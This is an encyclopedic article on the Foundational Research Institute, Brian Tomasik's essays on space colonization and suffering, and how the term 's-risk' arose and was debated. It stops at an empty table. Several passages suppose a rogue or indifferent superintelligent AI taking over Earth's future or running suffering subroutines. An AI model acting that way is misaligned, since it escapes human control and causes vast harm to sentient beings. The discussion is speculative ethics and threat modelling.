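# The Foundational Research Institute, 2013 to 2019, and the idea of s-risks

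## The institute and Brian Tomasik's essays

The Foundational Research Institute (FRI) was a small research group that looked for ways to reduce suffering in the long-term future. Brian Tomasik, an American software engineer and essayist, helped start it in July 2013. It later became a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a Swiss charity headquartered in Berlin for some years. Since March 2020 it has been called the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). Its best-known contribution is the idea of "s-risks", risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Much of the thinking behind that idea predates the term and appears in Tomasik's essays.

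FRI belonged to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with limited money and time. The Giordano Bruno Stiftung, a German foundation whose Swiss chapter was one of EAF's predecessors, describes the aim on its page *Effective Altruism* as improving the lives of as many sentient beings as possible. Sentient beings are those able to feel, which includes animals and, if software can feel, software. Many people in the movement give priority to existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. They usually argue that the future could hold vastly more lives than the present, so even a small change in the odds of reaching it matters enormously.

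FRI's staff also cared about the size of the future, but they worried more about what it might contain. Lukas Gloor and Adriano Mannino explained the ethics behind this worry in *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016). They use "suffering-focused ethics" for any moral view that gives primary or particular importance to preventing suffering, and they note that most such views allow that other things matter too. They offer four partly overlapping intuitions and do not expect every reader to share them all, since any one of them can justify the priority. Knutsson and Vinding, in a general introduction to these views, add that the main concern is usually severe suffering, not discomfort. The institute's official position was fairly moderate. In *Our Mission*, Gloor wrote that large amounts of happiness cannot easily outweigh extreme suffering such as torture or severe depression, and that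 FRI also valued happiness, flourishing and people's life goals. How someone weighs happiness against suffering affects how they judge extinction. Someone who expects a mostly happy future and counts the two equally will see its loss as a catastrophe, while someone with Gloor's weights first has to ask how much suffering that future would contain.

### From a website to an institute

Tomasik's website predates the institute. According to his *History of this website*, he wrote in June 2006 to David Pearce, a philosopher whose *Hedonistic Imperative* he had been reading, and Pearce soon reserved a web domain for his essays. Tomasik describes himself before then as a very ordinary utilitarian who thought creating new happiness was a moral priority. During 2006 he came to believe that happiness could not compare with the awfulness of torture, and in 2008 he changed the collection's title from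 "A Collection of Essays on Utilitarianism" to "Essays on Reducing Suffering". From 2009 he worked on Bing's search ranking at Microsoft. According to the Timelines wiki's *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*, he ran a Facebook poll on 11 July 2013 to name an organisation that would study future suffering, and left Microsoft that October to do research.

Volunteers did all of the institute's work in 2013, and its expenses in 2014 were only 28,422 US dollars, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page. Tomasik writes in his résumé that he raised the entire 2015 budget and hired the first full-time employee.

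The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) wrote years later that it had founded FRI in 2013, but its own accounts suggest that FRI came under it more gradually. In 2014 GBS Switzerland, a Basel association, reported that it did research "in collaboration with" FRI, which implies that FRI was a separate body. In 2015 the joint accounts of GBS Switzerland and a sister association listed FRI at 72,261 Swiss francs, or 6.5% of the total. GBS Switzerland handed all its activities and funds to EAF in November 2015, and from then on FRI was an EAF project. For 2016, EAF reported about 491,000 francs in donations for FRI.

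By 2017 FRI was working from Berlin. In 2018 the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) stopped its community-building in the German-speaking countries and turned towards research on s-risks. It moved its headquarters to London in 2019, with a team of six. EAF explained in its plans for 2020 that London made it easier to attract and keep staff and to work with researchers there and in Oxford.

The group took the name Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) on 6 March 2020, and Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) gave several reasons for the change. Staff found the FRI brand "confusing and grandiose", and outsiders had told them the same. The United Kingdom restricts the use of the word "institute", which also seemed too grand for the group and suggested that it mainly produced academic papers, when the staff also made grants, ran workshops and gave career advice. People confused EAF with the Centre for Effective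 Altruism. The team considered more than 600 ideas and chose a name without the word "suffering", because academics tended to connect it with direct charity or activism. CLR became an independent British charity at the end of 2021, and EAF ceased operations in 2025.

### Why colonizing space might multiply suffering

In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) asked whether people who want less suffering should hope that humanity spreads into space. He wrote the first version in December 2011, before FRI existed, and kept revising it until 2019.

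Tomasik doubts that anything like human values will control the future, so he doesn't count on our descendants becoming kinder and spreading that kindness outward. He borrows a scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which competition favours hyper-efficient agents with no use for fun, leisure or relationships. Only a "singleton", a single agent or government strong enough to control evolution, could prevent this. But the singleton might be an AI with a goal that humans find pointless, and even one with good goals might lose them as it modifies itself. So human values prevail only if a singleton arises, keeps its values stable, and had designers who cared about more than their own gain. Tomasik also doesn't expect greater intelligence to make agents moral. He doubts that there is any moral truth to discover, and he adds that discovering it would not be enough, because many brilliant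 people know what farm animals go through and eat meat anyway.

If humans do stay in control, they might make other planets habitable or seed them with life, and so spread wild animals, most of which die in pain soon after birth. Scientists with astronomical computing power might simulate evolution, minds or wars in enough detail for the simulated creatures to feel pain. Advanced AI might rely on suffering subroutines, which are processes inside a larger computer system that may themselves be able to suffer. Tomasik also finds it plausible that something nobody has thought of yet will cause more suffering than all of these.

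For each mechanism, he looks for one that works the other way and usually finds it weaker. Pearce had imagined "cosmic rescue missions" to relieve the suffering of animals on other planets. Tomasik replies that nobody has found such animals, that alien life may be mostly bacteria and plants, and that it is unclear whether humanity would want to pay for the trip. His most general argument is that life on a planet captures only a tiny fraction of the energy its star radiates. A civilization that harvests the rest can run orders of magnitude more intelligent computation than biology does, so total suffering increases unless suffering is exceedingly rare in those computations. He thinks this would hold even if every planet within reach were full of suffering animals and humanity set out to help them all.

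Tomasik puts the probability that colonization would cause more suffering than it prevents at about 70%. He reached this figure by judgment, without a model. It covers only suffering, and he grants that colonization would plausibly increase happiness too, so a reader who gives the two equal weight can accept the 70% and still favor colonization. The energy argument depends on what share of future computation can feel pain, which nobody knows. If advanced software mostly lacks feelings, running more of it would add little suffering.

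Supporters of a long future can answer that humanity should survive, learn more, and stop expanding if expansion turns out to be bad. Tomasik objects that this option has value only if the people who hold it use it well. He expects that most people, if given a vast new source of computing power, will use it to run more minds, some of which will suffer terribly.

Does it follow that preventing human extinction does harm? In another essay Tomasik had at first given a mild answer. He would press a button to prevent colonization, he wrote, but people who work on existential risk are not pressing the opposite button. They work on things like nuclear war and pandemics, and for every disaster that ended technological progress for good there would be many that left survivors more frightened and aggressive, and their descendants worse colonizers. He tried some numbers on nuclear winter. If colonization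 has a 70% chance of being bad and a 30% chance of being equally good, its expected value is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. Removing a 0.4% risk of a permanent standstill then costs 0.4 × 0.004 = 0.0016. Removing a 16% risk of a survivable nuclear war, which would make the future 5% more barbaric, gains 0.16 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0016, where 0.2 is the chance that colonization happens at all. The two cancel, and Tomasik admitted that he had rigged the figures to make them do so. (Strictly, averting a standstill leads to colonization only one time in five on his own figures, which would tip the balance in favour of prevention.)

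On 19 March 2013 Tomasik noted at the top of the essay that, after more reading, he was less convinced by its argument and more worried that people who reduce extinction risk might be causing astronomical amounts of net suffering in expectation.

### If humans stay home, will aliens come?

If humans don't colonize the galaxy, another civilization may. Tomasik thinks humans are likely more empathetic than the average civilization, so perhaps people who want to reduce suffering should want humans to get there first.

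In one example, he scores colonization by random aliens at −1 and colonization by humans with humane values at −0.5, where negative numbers stand for suffering. If nobody colonizes the region, the score is 0. Let P be the probability that aliens colonize our region later if humans do not. Staying home then has an expected value of −P and colonizing has an expected value of −0.5, so colonizing is better whenever P is greater than 0.5.

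But humane people may lose control along the way. Let Q be the probability that uncompassionate forces, such as evolutionary competition or a rogue AI, take over Earth's colonization, and suppose that the result is then as bad as alien colonization, −1. The expected value of colonizing from Earth becomes

−1 × Q + (−0.5) × (1 − Q).

With Q = 0.5, that comes to −0.5 − 0.25 = −0.75. Staying home is still worth −P, so colonizing is better only if P > 0.75. Tomasik finds it hard to be more than 75% sure that aliens would come, given that we have seen no sign of any, though he mentions an argument that the probability is quite high. He suspects that 0.5 is too low for Q.

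The result depends on the risk of a takeover, Q, and the harm done by humane colonization, h, both 0.5 in the example. The threshold for P is Q + h(1 − Q), or 0.75. It falls to 0.55 if the risk of a takeover is 0.1, or if humane colonizers cause a tenth of the aliens' suffering instead of half. With Q still at 0.5, if humane colonizers prevented as much suffering as aliens cause, the threshold would be zero, and any chance of aliens would be a reason to colonize. The example therefore cannot show that colonization is bad, because it assumes that even humane colonizers would add a good deal of suffering. The 70% rests on much the same judgment.

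Tomasik also varies the harm of a rogue AI, assuming that aliens are as likely as humans to build one. If rogue AI causes no suffering, the threshold is still 0.5. If it is ten times as harmful as ordinary alien colonization, the threshold is about 0.95. He also doubts the premise that favours humans, because minds that humans build would resemble our own, and more of what happened in them might count as suffering by our standards. He remains uncertain whether colonization from Earth would be better or worse than none. He also considers whether human restraint might make restraint slightly more likely among civilizations that reason as we do, but finds this argument weak. Caspar Oesterheld, another FRI researcher, later used similar reasoning to argue for cooperation with distant civilizations.

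### Why he would not fight the colonizers

Tomasik thought it would be a mistake for people who believed all this to try to stop space travel. He argued that somebody would probably go on developing the technology, and that those who did would end up with most of the world's power and, by selection, a strong wish to settle space. Suffering reducers would have only a tiny chance of complete victory if they fought them, but a better chance of getting an appreciable part of what they wanted if they accepted colonization in exchange for safeguards against suffering. Tomasik resisted this conclusion at first and credits Carl Shulman, a researcher in effective altruism, with persuading him.

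In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) illustrates the point with two movements. Deep ecologists want to preserve ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them, while animal welfarists want to end that suffering even if most wild habitats disappear. In his example, the two are racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, which would let the winner impose its values on the future. Each has a 50% chance of winning. The outcome is worth 100 to the winner and 0 to the loser, so each side's expected value is 50.

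The welfarists then offer to remove 60% of the suffering wild animals while keeping some of every kind. They would start with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that the big animals do not need. The welfarists value this outcome at 60. The ecologists might also rate it at about 60, because they value diversity and majestic animals more than numbers, so each side would get a certain gain instead of a 50-50 gamble.

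Such a deal works because both sides can satisfy their most important wishes first and care less about the rest. An agent that valued each further gain more than the last would not want the deal. Tomasik imagines one that values a brain by the square of its size. Half the matter in the universe would give it a quarter of the maximum value, while a coin toss for all the matter would have an expected value of half the maximum. He thinks such agents are rare.

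The terms of a compromise depend on each side's power, which matters to a group as small as the suffering reducers. When Tomasik gives the ecologists an 80% chance of winning, the welfarists can expect only 20 from a fight. He then applies John Nash's standard bargaining rule, which picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains. The welfarists end up with about 34, which is more than they could expect from fighting but far less than the ecologists' total of about 88.

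Tomasik uses the prisoner's dilemma to explain why rival factions would keep the bargain. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments in which strategies played the game against each other repeatedly. The most successful never defected first, though they did retaliate. Tomasik reasons that the factions are in a similar position, since they repeatedly choose where to spend money and which policies to push. He concludes that suffering reducers should cooperate first, and withdraw their help for a while if the colonizers do not reciprocate.

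Tomasik concedes that the race for the first general AI is itself a one-shot dilemma, although it has many intermediate steps, and that deals are much harder to maintain once one faction controls everything unopposed. Axelrod's results are a good reason to cooperate while each side still needs the other, but not a reason to expect the winner to honor a deal afterwards.

Tomasik's other reason for restraint was the risk to reputation. Most people already care about preventing suffering, but he feared that a hostile campaign could turn "suffering reducer" into a term of abuse, much as the Unabomber's crimes gave people an easy way to smear critics of technology.

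### Who decides what suffers?

Any estimate of future suffering depends on a view about which physical systems can suffer. Tomasik's view is unusual. He holds that consciousness is nothing more than the processes in a brain, and that the word is a label we apply to some physical systems. For him, asking whether a digital mind is really conscious is like asking whether a rock that people eat on is really a table. Philosophers call this position analytic functionalism. Tomasik thinks we choose which systems the label covers, and he applies it broadly. In *Brian Tomasik, Research Lead, Foundational Research Institute* (2016), a summary of an interview about which beings deserve moral concern, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy called his position a "brand of panpsychism". Panpsychism is the doctrine that mind is present to some degree everywhere. In the essay on colonization, he gives a probability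 of perhaps 10% that enough reflection would lead him to see suffering in significant portions of the physical world.

Mike Johnson of the Qualia Research Institute, a group with a rival theory of consciousness, attacked this view in a forum post that Timelines dates to 20 July 2017. He argued that if suffering has no correct definition, people who disagree about whether something suffers cannot settle the question. Tomasik, for example, believes that animals suffer a great deal, while the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also thinks of minds as computations, is confident that they do not. Johnson thought that a theory that couldn't be used to tell whether dogs suffer had no chance of working for artificial minds.

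Johnson's other main argument started from Tomasik's view that there is no objective fact about which computation a physical system performs. For example, when someone shakes a bag of popcorn, the moving kernels have simulated someone's torture under some contrived interpretation, but not under many others. From this premise, Johnson concluded that there can be no fact about which systems suffer. His own institute assumed that a mathematical object can represent any experience precisely, and he proposed that the object's symmetry corresponds to how pleasant the experience is. He acknowledged that he did not yet know whether the theory's predictions were right.

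Max Daniel, then FRI's executive director, replied to the complaint about definitions that the concept of a table has the same supposed defect, yet nobody finds talk of tables problematic. A colleague compared "consciousness" with "life", which has fuzzy edges, and contrasted it with "water", which is H2O. On that view, an all-encompassing definition of consciousness is hard to find, and lacking one is not a serious problem. Tomasik replied to the popcorn puzzle that some interpretations of a physical system are more natural and useful than others. Johnson agreed and asked for a systematic account of which ones are.

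Others at FRI said the institute had no shared metaphysics for critics to attack. One researcher was sceptical of the claim that suffering has no objective definition, and was working on three papers that did not assume it. Another staff member said the team had included people who believe conscious experience is real in the very sense Tomasik rejects.

That answers the objection better for the institute's other work than for Tomasik's forecasts. The concept of a table can be vague without causing problems because the borderline cases rarely matter. In Tomasik's estimates, however, borderline cases such as simulated animals, subroutines and alien minds account for most of the total suffering. Two people could agree on every physical fact about a future civilization and still disagree about whether it contained astronomical suffering or hardly any. A precise theory such as Johnson's would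 end the disagreement only if both had grounds to trust it, and in 2017 Johnson was still waiting to find out whether it was true.

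## What "s-risk" means and how it entered effective altruism

Tomasik called his essay on space colonization *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, and "s-risk" is short for nearly the same phrase. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, an article on FRI's website, introduced the abbreviation in September 2016. A footnote credits Tomasik with having "essentially coined the term". The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) later wrote that Gloor "helped coin and establish" it. These accounts can both be true if the idea and most of the words came from Tomasik and the abbreviation came from the article.

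Althaus and Gloor originally defined an s-risk as an event that would cause astronomical suffering, "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". Their online text has changed since 2016, so this wording comes from a 2017 quotation by Tobias Baumann, another writer on the subject. An existential risk threatens humanity's survival or potential. Althaus and Gloor thought it unfortunate that this older concept grouped extinction with events that fill the future with suffering, since many people would agree that extinction is not the worst thing that could happen.

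They separate the two concepts by imagining a future that already contains 10^35 happy individuals and an event that adds 10^25 unhappy ones. The event is an s-risk because 10^25 is more than a million billion times the number of people now alive. It is not an existential risk, because humanity has survived and flourished on an enormous scale. They allow that it might be one in a weak sense, since the future would have been better if the extra 10^25 had been happy. There is one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones, which would be less than one person on a planet with Earth's present population. The original definition depends only on the total amount of suffering, not on that proportion.

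Max Daniel introduced s-risks to newcomers in June 2017, in a talk at EA Global Boston, a conference for effective altruists. Daniel (2017), in *S-risks*, ranked risks by how many individuals they affect and how badly they affect each one. Extinction would affect all future generations and remove everything of value, while an s-risk could affect sentient life throughout the universe and would add things that are worse than nothing. He compared the severity of an s-risk to that of factory farming, but on a far larger scale. By this ranking, s-risks are the worst existential risks, a claim he also made in the talk's title.

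That doesn't fit the case of the 10^25 very well, and in June 2019 FRI revised the written version of the talk to say more about such cases. Suppose a quarter of the universe is full of suffering and the rest is full of happiness. Someone who thinks this could be humanity's full potential will call it only an s-risk, while someone who thinks that potential includes freedom from severe suffering will also call it an existential risk. Baumann had sorted the possibilities similarly in 2017. An uncontrolled AI could be both kinds of risk, an empty universe is only an existential risk, and a thriving civilization that runs on suffering subroutines is only an s-risk.

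### The argument of 2016

Althaus and Gloor thought that the future's expected happiness exceeds its expected suffering, plausibly by quite a bit, if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally. They were less sure that the median future would be positive, because much of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely futures that contain vast amounts of it. Prominent effective altruists had privately told them that happiness would exceed suffering by a million to one, a ratio Althaus and Gloor considered far too high.

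They gave psychological reasons for such optimism. People overestimate the chance of good events, and they judge a scenario more probable when they want it to happen. Thinking about vast suffering every day is depressing, while working for survival or utopia also fits people's wish to save themselves and their families. These biases could explain why people neglect s-risks, but they are not evidence that s-risks are likely, and pessimists could have biases too.

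The argument about probability is that astronomical suffering could come about in many separate ways, so at least one may be fairly likely even if each is improbable. A powerful AI might create suffering minds because they were useful to it, a side in a conflict might threaten to create them, or something might happen that nobody has thought of. Psychologists have found that people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several events will happen. Twenty independent routes with a probability of 1% each give about an 18% chance that at least one occurs. But if each has a probability of one in a million, the chance is only about one in 50,000, so the argument needs some reason to think that the individual routes are not that unlikely. Althaus and Gloor offered evolution as a precedent, since it was indifferent to suffering and produced a great deal of it in wild animals.

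They acknowledged in a footnote that the same reasoning applies to happiness, since an indifferent AI might also create happy subroutines by accident. They replied that people value complicated things, such as a happy life with a history and relationships, and that few arrangements of matter provide them. More arrangements would amount to strong suffering, so accidents are more likely to produce suffering than anything we would value highly. This argument depends on a person's values, and someone who counts only pleasure and pain has less reason to expect the accidents to turn out badly.

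They also saw uncertainty as a reason to doubt the million-to-one ratio. They argued that anyone who admits their model of the future may be wrong should move towards a more even ratio, and would need an enormous amount of evidence to defend an extreme one.

Althaus and Gloor compared preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets, where the prizes range from utopia to unprecedented suffering. The tickets are worth having only if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering is greater than the buyer's "exchange rate", the amount of happiness needed to make up for one unit of suffering. Baumann described a version of this test that he credited to Althaus. Let N be the exchange rate and E the expected amount of suffering divided by the expected amount of happiness. The future is then worth having if

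N × E < 1.

Suppose two people both expect a hundred times as much happiness as suffering, so E = 0.01. For one of them, N is 10, so the product is 0.1 and the future looks very good. For the other, N is 1,000, so the product is 10 and the same future looks terrible.

Even someone who finds the future worth having might work on s-risks if that work does more good per hour or per dollar, and Althaus and Gloor thought it might. They reasoned that creating a utopia requires a very specific outcome, while preventing the worst futures only requires avoiding a few broad kinds of outcome. FRI was also the only organization that made s-risks its main focus, so they expected that some of the easiest and most useful work remained undone. S-risks were indeed neglected in 2016, but their tractability was more of a hope, because nobody had yet shown that any particular project made astronomical suffering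 less likely.

### The case for taking s-risks seriously

In Boston, Daniel warned that preventing s-risks isn't necessarily the best thing to do just because they are the worst risks, since a terrible risk may be extremely improbable or impossible to reduce. He then argued that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI. Superintelligent AI and artificial minds that can feel would be enough to make them possible, and people who worried about AI were already discussing both. He also distinguished his argument from Pascal's wager, in which the horror of hell is supposed to justify religious observance however improbable hell may be. Daniel wanted people to estimate the probability of s-risks from what they know about science and the world, and he thought it would not be negligible.

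Daniel's comparison with extinction leaves out a step. An AI can kill everyone whether or not machines can suffer, but most of his examples of s-risks also require that machines can suffer and that someone, or some AI, builds them in huge numbers. He pointed out that most current theories of mind allow for artificial sentience in principle, which makes this step possible, but he gave no figures for how probable it is.

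Baumann, who said in September 2017 that he was in close contact with FRI but neither employed nor paid by it, made a similar case in writing. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *s risk* dates his introduction to s-risks to 15 August 2017, and he posted a list of frequently asked questions on 18 September. Baumann (2017) relied heavily on the example of factory farming. Hardly anyone wanted animals to suffer, but new technology made it cheap to keep them in terrible conditions, and most people did not care enough to prevent it. If artificial minds turn out to be useful and able to suffer, the same could happen to them, and their suffering might be harder to notice because they would be so unlike us.

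He described two kinds of s-risk in the introduction and added a third in 2018, according to *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni's later overview for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR).

- Incidental s-risks arise when an efficient way of doing something happens to involve suffering, as when a civilization runs its economy on suffering subroutines.
- Agential s-risks arise when someone wants to cause harm, out of sadism or as part of a conflict. A cruel dictator with advanced technology would be an example.
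- Natural s-risks arise without anyone's intervention. If wild animals live on many other planets as they do on Earth, and nobody helps them, their suffering would belong here.

The categories are useful because different kinds of s-risk need different remedies. Wider moral concern could prevent many incidental s-risks but would do little to stop a sadist. The categories also separate cases that look alike. If people carried wildlife to other planets without thinking about the animals' suffering, DiGiovanni would count the result as incidental.

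Baumann stressed that a person can worry about s-risks without being a pessimist. It is enough to think that the probability of a very bad outcome is not negligible, even if a future without suffering is also quite possible.

### Would a surviving humanity do more good than harm?

Other effective altruists were more hopeful. In *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good*, Ben West (2017) described how a friend had talked him out of his pessimism over lunch in 2014. West had looked at the billions of animals on factory farms and assumed that the trend would continue. His friend replied that people are lazy rather than evil. They tolerate cruelty when it is the easiest way to get what they want, but the most efficient solutions to problems do not seem to need it. Meat grown without an animal should eventually be cheaper than a chicken and replace it, just as trucks replaced mules. People are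 also willing to make a small effort to avoid causing suffering, and technology will reduce the effort needed.

The weak point is the claim that efficient solutions do not need suffering. One commenter imagined a player who wants a realistic historical game and lazily fills it with conscious characters. With enough computing power, a few such players could cause astronomical suffering. Another suggested that suffering might be linked to learning. Even if the share of suffering falls, the total could rise as the population grows.

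Tomasik raised a different doubt. He put the chance that the long-run future would be very alien to human values at perhaps more than 80%, and he thought an alien future was about as likely to be bad as good. That makes the probability of a bad future at least 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. West answered that if alien futures average out at around zero, and futures with recognizably human values are good, the expected value is still positive. Tomasik agreed that it plausibly was by the values of many people on the forum, though not by his own. By then they largely agreed on the facts, and West did not think his argument showed that s-risks could be dismissed.

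In January 2018 Gloor tried to work out what follows for people on each side. He called a moral view "downside-focused" if, given what we know about the world, it mainly recommends making bad things less likely, and "upside-focused" if it mainly recommends bringing about very good futures. When a reader objected that this grouped very different views together, he replied that those views would still recommend much the same projects. He put the dividing line very roughly at an exchange rate of 100, and mentioned 1,000 as a more cautious figure.

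One of his examples shows why downside-focused people care so much about the worst cases. Suppose there is a 10% chance that life on Earth goes on as it is now, and a 10% chance of a future with astronomical suffering. Cutting the chance of the second future by one percentage point would prevent more suffering than turning the first into a paradise, as long as the second contains more than ten times as much suffering as the first, and by definition it contains vastly more.

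Gloor then asked whether downside-focused people should want to prevent pandemics and nuclear war. He estimated that such a catastrophe would have about an 80 to 93% chance of only delaying space colonization, because the survivors would rebuild. Preventing all such catastrophes would therefore make colonization 10 to 20% more likely, which would also raise the risk of astronomical suffering. But it would also avoid the possibility, which Tomasik had already raised, that a civilization rebuilt by survivors would be a worse colonizer. Gloor judged, without much confidence, that the extra colonization mattered more, and concluded that this work was unpromising for downside-focused people. His 10 to 20% assumes that a catastrophe would otherwise be certain. If its chance is one in five, the increase is about 2 to 4%, but the benefits of prevention shrink in the same proportion, so his comparison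 still holds. He thought work on making AI safe was more promising, since a rogue AI might well colonize space itself.

A long article on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2018 took a more favorable view of efforts to prevent human extinction. It measured value by adding up everyone's welfare, good and bad. It argued that powerful future agents will probably want some of what we want, or things we don't mind either way, and will very rarely want exactly what we consider bad. If humanity dies out, aliens or another species from Earth might colonize space instead, and might do it worse. The article also argued that efforts to prevent extinction often promote peace and cooperation. It concluded that, on most views that judge actions by their results, the overall value of these efforts is somewhere between neutral and extremely positive.

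An important assumption in the article was that side effects on beings with no power would average out at zero. A reader objected that people had been indifferent to chickens, and that the side effects on chickens were confinement, disease and chronic pain. The reply was that this part of the article was speculative and that its other arguments carried more weight. In July 2021 a critic on the forum argued that the case failed for people with suffering-focused values, because a spacefaring humanity was unlikely to relieve more suffering than it caused. The critic still opposed any disruptive or violent attempt to make extinction more likely, partly because it would disgrace the cause of reducing suffering.

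### Rules for talking about pessimism

EAF worried about that too. By its own account, people working on s-risks and people working on existential risks had collaborated little until 2018. In 2019 it worked with Nick Beckstead, then a program officer at Open Philanthropy, to produce two sets of guidelines for discussing what is at stake in the long-term future. Beckstead's encouraged writers to include the beliefs and priorities of people who worry about s-risks. EAF's asked writers with a pessimistic view of the future to consider emphasizing cooperation and moral uncertainty, to concentrate on practical questions where possible, and to anticipate how readers might misunderstand them.

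The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) gave two main reasons for its own guidelines. It felt responsible for making sure that anyone persuaded by its writings would also reject violence. It also expected major funders to take more interest in s-risks, and mentioned Open Philanthropy, which had awarded it $1 million over two years. EAF sent the guidelines to the most active authors before publishing them, and some people in its network were unhappy with the result. It later admitted that it should have asked for more feedback and published the full text sooner. Because authors now had a strategic reason to sound less bleak, the milder tone of later writing on s-risks is poor evidence that they had become more hopeful.

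### The new definition

In November 2018, EAF launched its fund and described s-risks as "worst-case risks". A commenter quoted the example of the 10^25 unhappy beings, said that a future with ten billion happy people for every unhappy one would be "a pretty amazing outcome", and asked whether the fund's managers thought human extinction would be better. One manager answered that he did and a fellow manager did not, but that this would not affect their grants, because they wanted to avoid anything slightly good on some moral views and very bad on others. He added that EAF was already considering reserving the term "s-risk" for the few percent of scenarios that account for most of the expected suffering.

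Another reader was puzzled by a future like those in 1950s science fiction, in which people settle many planets and live on them much as we do on Earth. Its total suffering would vastly exceed Earth's, so it would count as an s-risk, but it was not obvious that it would be a catastrophe.

EAF changed the definition of s-risks to risks of events that bring about suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means relative to the total future suffering that we should expect and could do something about. The online version of the 2016 article has the new wording and lists August 2019 as its last edit date. But it also uses the name Center on Long-Term Risk, which dates from March 2020, so someone must have changed the text after that.

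Gloor later explained the change in a comment on the forum post *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*. Under the old definition, he wrote, a "galaxy-wide utopia where people still suffer headaches every now and then" could count as an s-risk, and readers might think FRI wanted to prevent the whole utopia. The old definition also covered events too small to be a priority even for people who care most about suffering, which made s-risks in general look unimportant.

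The article still includes the example of 10^25 unhappy beings, although it may fail the new test. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance of a future with 10^35 beings who suffer just as much. That chance alone adds 10^29 to the expected number of unhappy beings, ten thousand times the number in the example.

A commenter on the fund's announcement pointed out a stranger problem with requiring an s-risk to significantly raise expected future suffering. If a catastrophe that would cause tremendous suffering is almost certain to happen, our expectation already includes nearly all of that suffering, so the expected total hardly rises when the catastrophe happens. It would then not qualify as an s-risk, although it is the kind of event the term ought to cover.

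Let p be the probability of the catastrophe, S the suffering it would cause, and B the suffering expected from everything else. The expected total is B + pS. If the catastrophe happens, the total becomes B + S, an increase of only (1 − p)S, which is close to zero when p is close to 1. The commenter suggested comparing a world where the catastrophe happens with one where it does not. The difference is then S, however likely the catastrophe is, and the catastrophe qualifies as an s-risk if S is large compared with B + pS.

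The commenter noticed that this repair also has an odd consequence. Suppose that S is 100 and the expected total is 200, so the catastrophe clearly counts. Then scientists discover an unrelated danger with a 10% chance of causing a million units of suffering. The expected total rises to 100,200, and the original catastrophe, now about 0.1% of it, may no longer be an s-risk even though nothing about it has changed. That is tolerable if the term is a tool for deciding what to work on, since priorities do shift when a larger danger appears, but awkward if the term is supposed to describe a kind of event. CLR has not said how large a share counts as "significant".

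### The term in 2025 and 2026

Both definitions remain in use. DiGiovanni's 2023 guide for CLR uses the new one. In it, DiGiovanni concedes that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction, a point that is hard to find in the talks and articles of 2017. DiGiovanni adds that this limits the value of working on s-risks for people who expect the future to be very good. In 2022 the career advice group 80,000 Hours listed s-risks as a "potential highest priority area", meaning a problem that might prove to be among the most pressing if people examined it more thoroughly.

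The field was still small in 2025. The Alignment Forum's topic page *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)* listed only two effective altruist organizations that mainly researched how to prevent s-risks, CLR and the Center for Reducing Suffering, which hosts Baumann's introduction. The two have close ties. By 2026 Baumann was one of three managers of the grantmaking fund that EAF had started, and CLR recorded a grant of 1,200 pounds that March.

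Simon Knutsson, a philosopher at Stockholm University and the Center for Reducing Suffering, kept to the older kind of definition in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (2025), using a version that Baumann published in 2022. He counts a future with both happy and terrible lives as an s-risk if it contains vast severe suffering. He is not persuaded that the happy lives might make up for the terrible ones, and he draws on the ethics of imposing risks on other people to explain why. He argues that a driver may put pedestrians in slightly more danger to rush a badly injured person to the hospital, but not merely to make a passenger's pleasure more intense. Knutsson calls the passenger's added pleasure a "pure benefit", meaning a gain that does not reduce anything bad.

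He thinks that colonizing space to create happy lives resembles the drive for pleasure. If it went wrong, the people who suffered could not have agreed to the risk, and they would probably be different people from those who would have been happy if it had gone well. He concludes that people should generally try to prevent extinction only in ways that do not also increase the risk of severe, large-scale suffering. Preventing wars would meet this condition, and trying to make people more compassionate might too.

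Someone who believes that creating happy lives is important in itself will reject the comparison with the passenger's pleasure. Knutsson doubts that positive value exists at all, though he says his analysis does not simply apply that view. If Gloor was right that preventing catastrophes makes space colonization more likely, much ordinary work against pandemics could break Knutsson's rule, even though that work also saves people alive today.

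## How superintelligence could cause or prevent astronomical suffering

In 2017 FRI published its main paper on superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. Gloor wrote it with Kaj Sotala, who had earlier worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) argues that such an AI could fill the future with suffering or stop others from doing so. Sotala and Gloor think a risk deserves work if its outcome would be severe, it is reasonably probable, and people can make it less likely or less bad. They claim that s-risks meet all three conditions. In 2018 Gloor judged that AI safety work was more promising for downside-focused people than preventing pandemics.

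### How bad the outcomes could be

People often say that some fates are worse than death. In one survey that Sotala and Gloor cite, a majority of seriously ill hospital patients said it would be worse than death to be unable to get out of bed or to need a feeding tube to live. Their paper applies this idea to civilizations and defines three outcomes.

- In an astronomical suffering outcome, some fraction of the population at some time suffers so terribly that the total overwhelms all the suffering in Earth's history.
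- In a net suffering outcome, people with mostly unhappy lives outnumber people with mostly happy lives at some time.
- In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, the unhappy lives are still more numerous after counting everyone who will ever live.

The paper scores a happy life as +1, an unhappy life as −1 and a life that never begins as 0. In a hypothetical case, ten people each represent the population of a galaxy, and a second generation of ten replaces them. The unhappy ones live in agony, and nobody comes afterwards.

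| First generation | Second generation | Total | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
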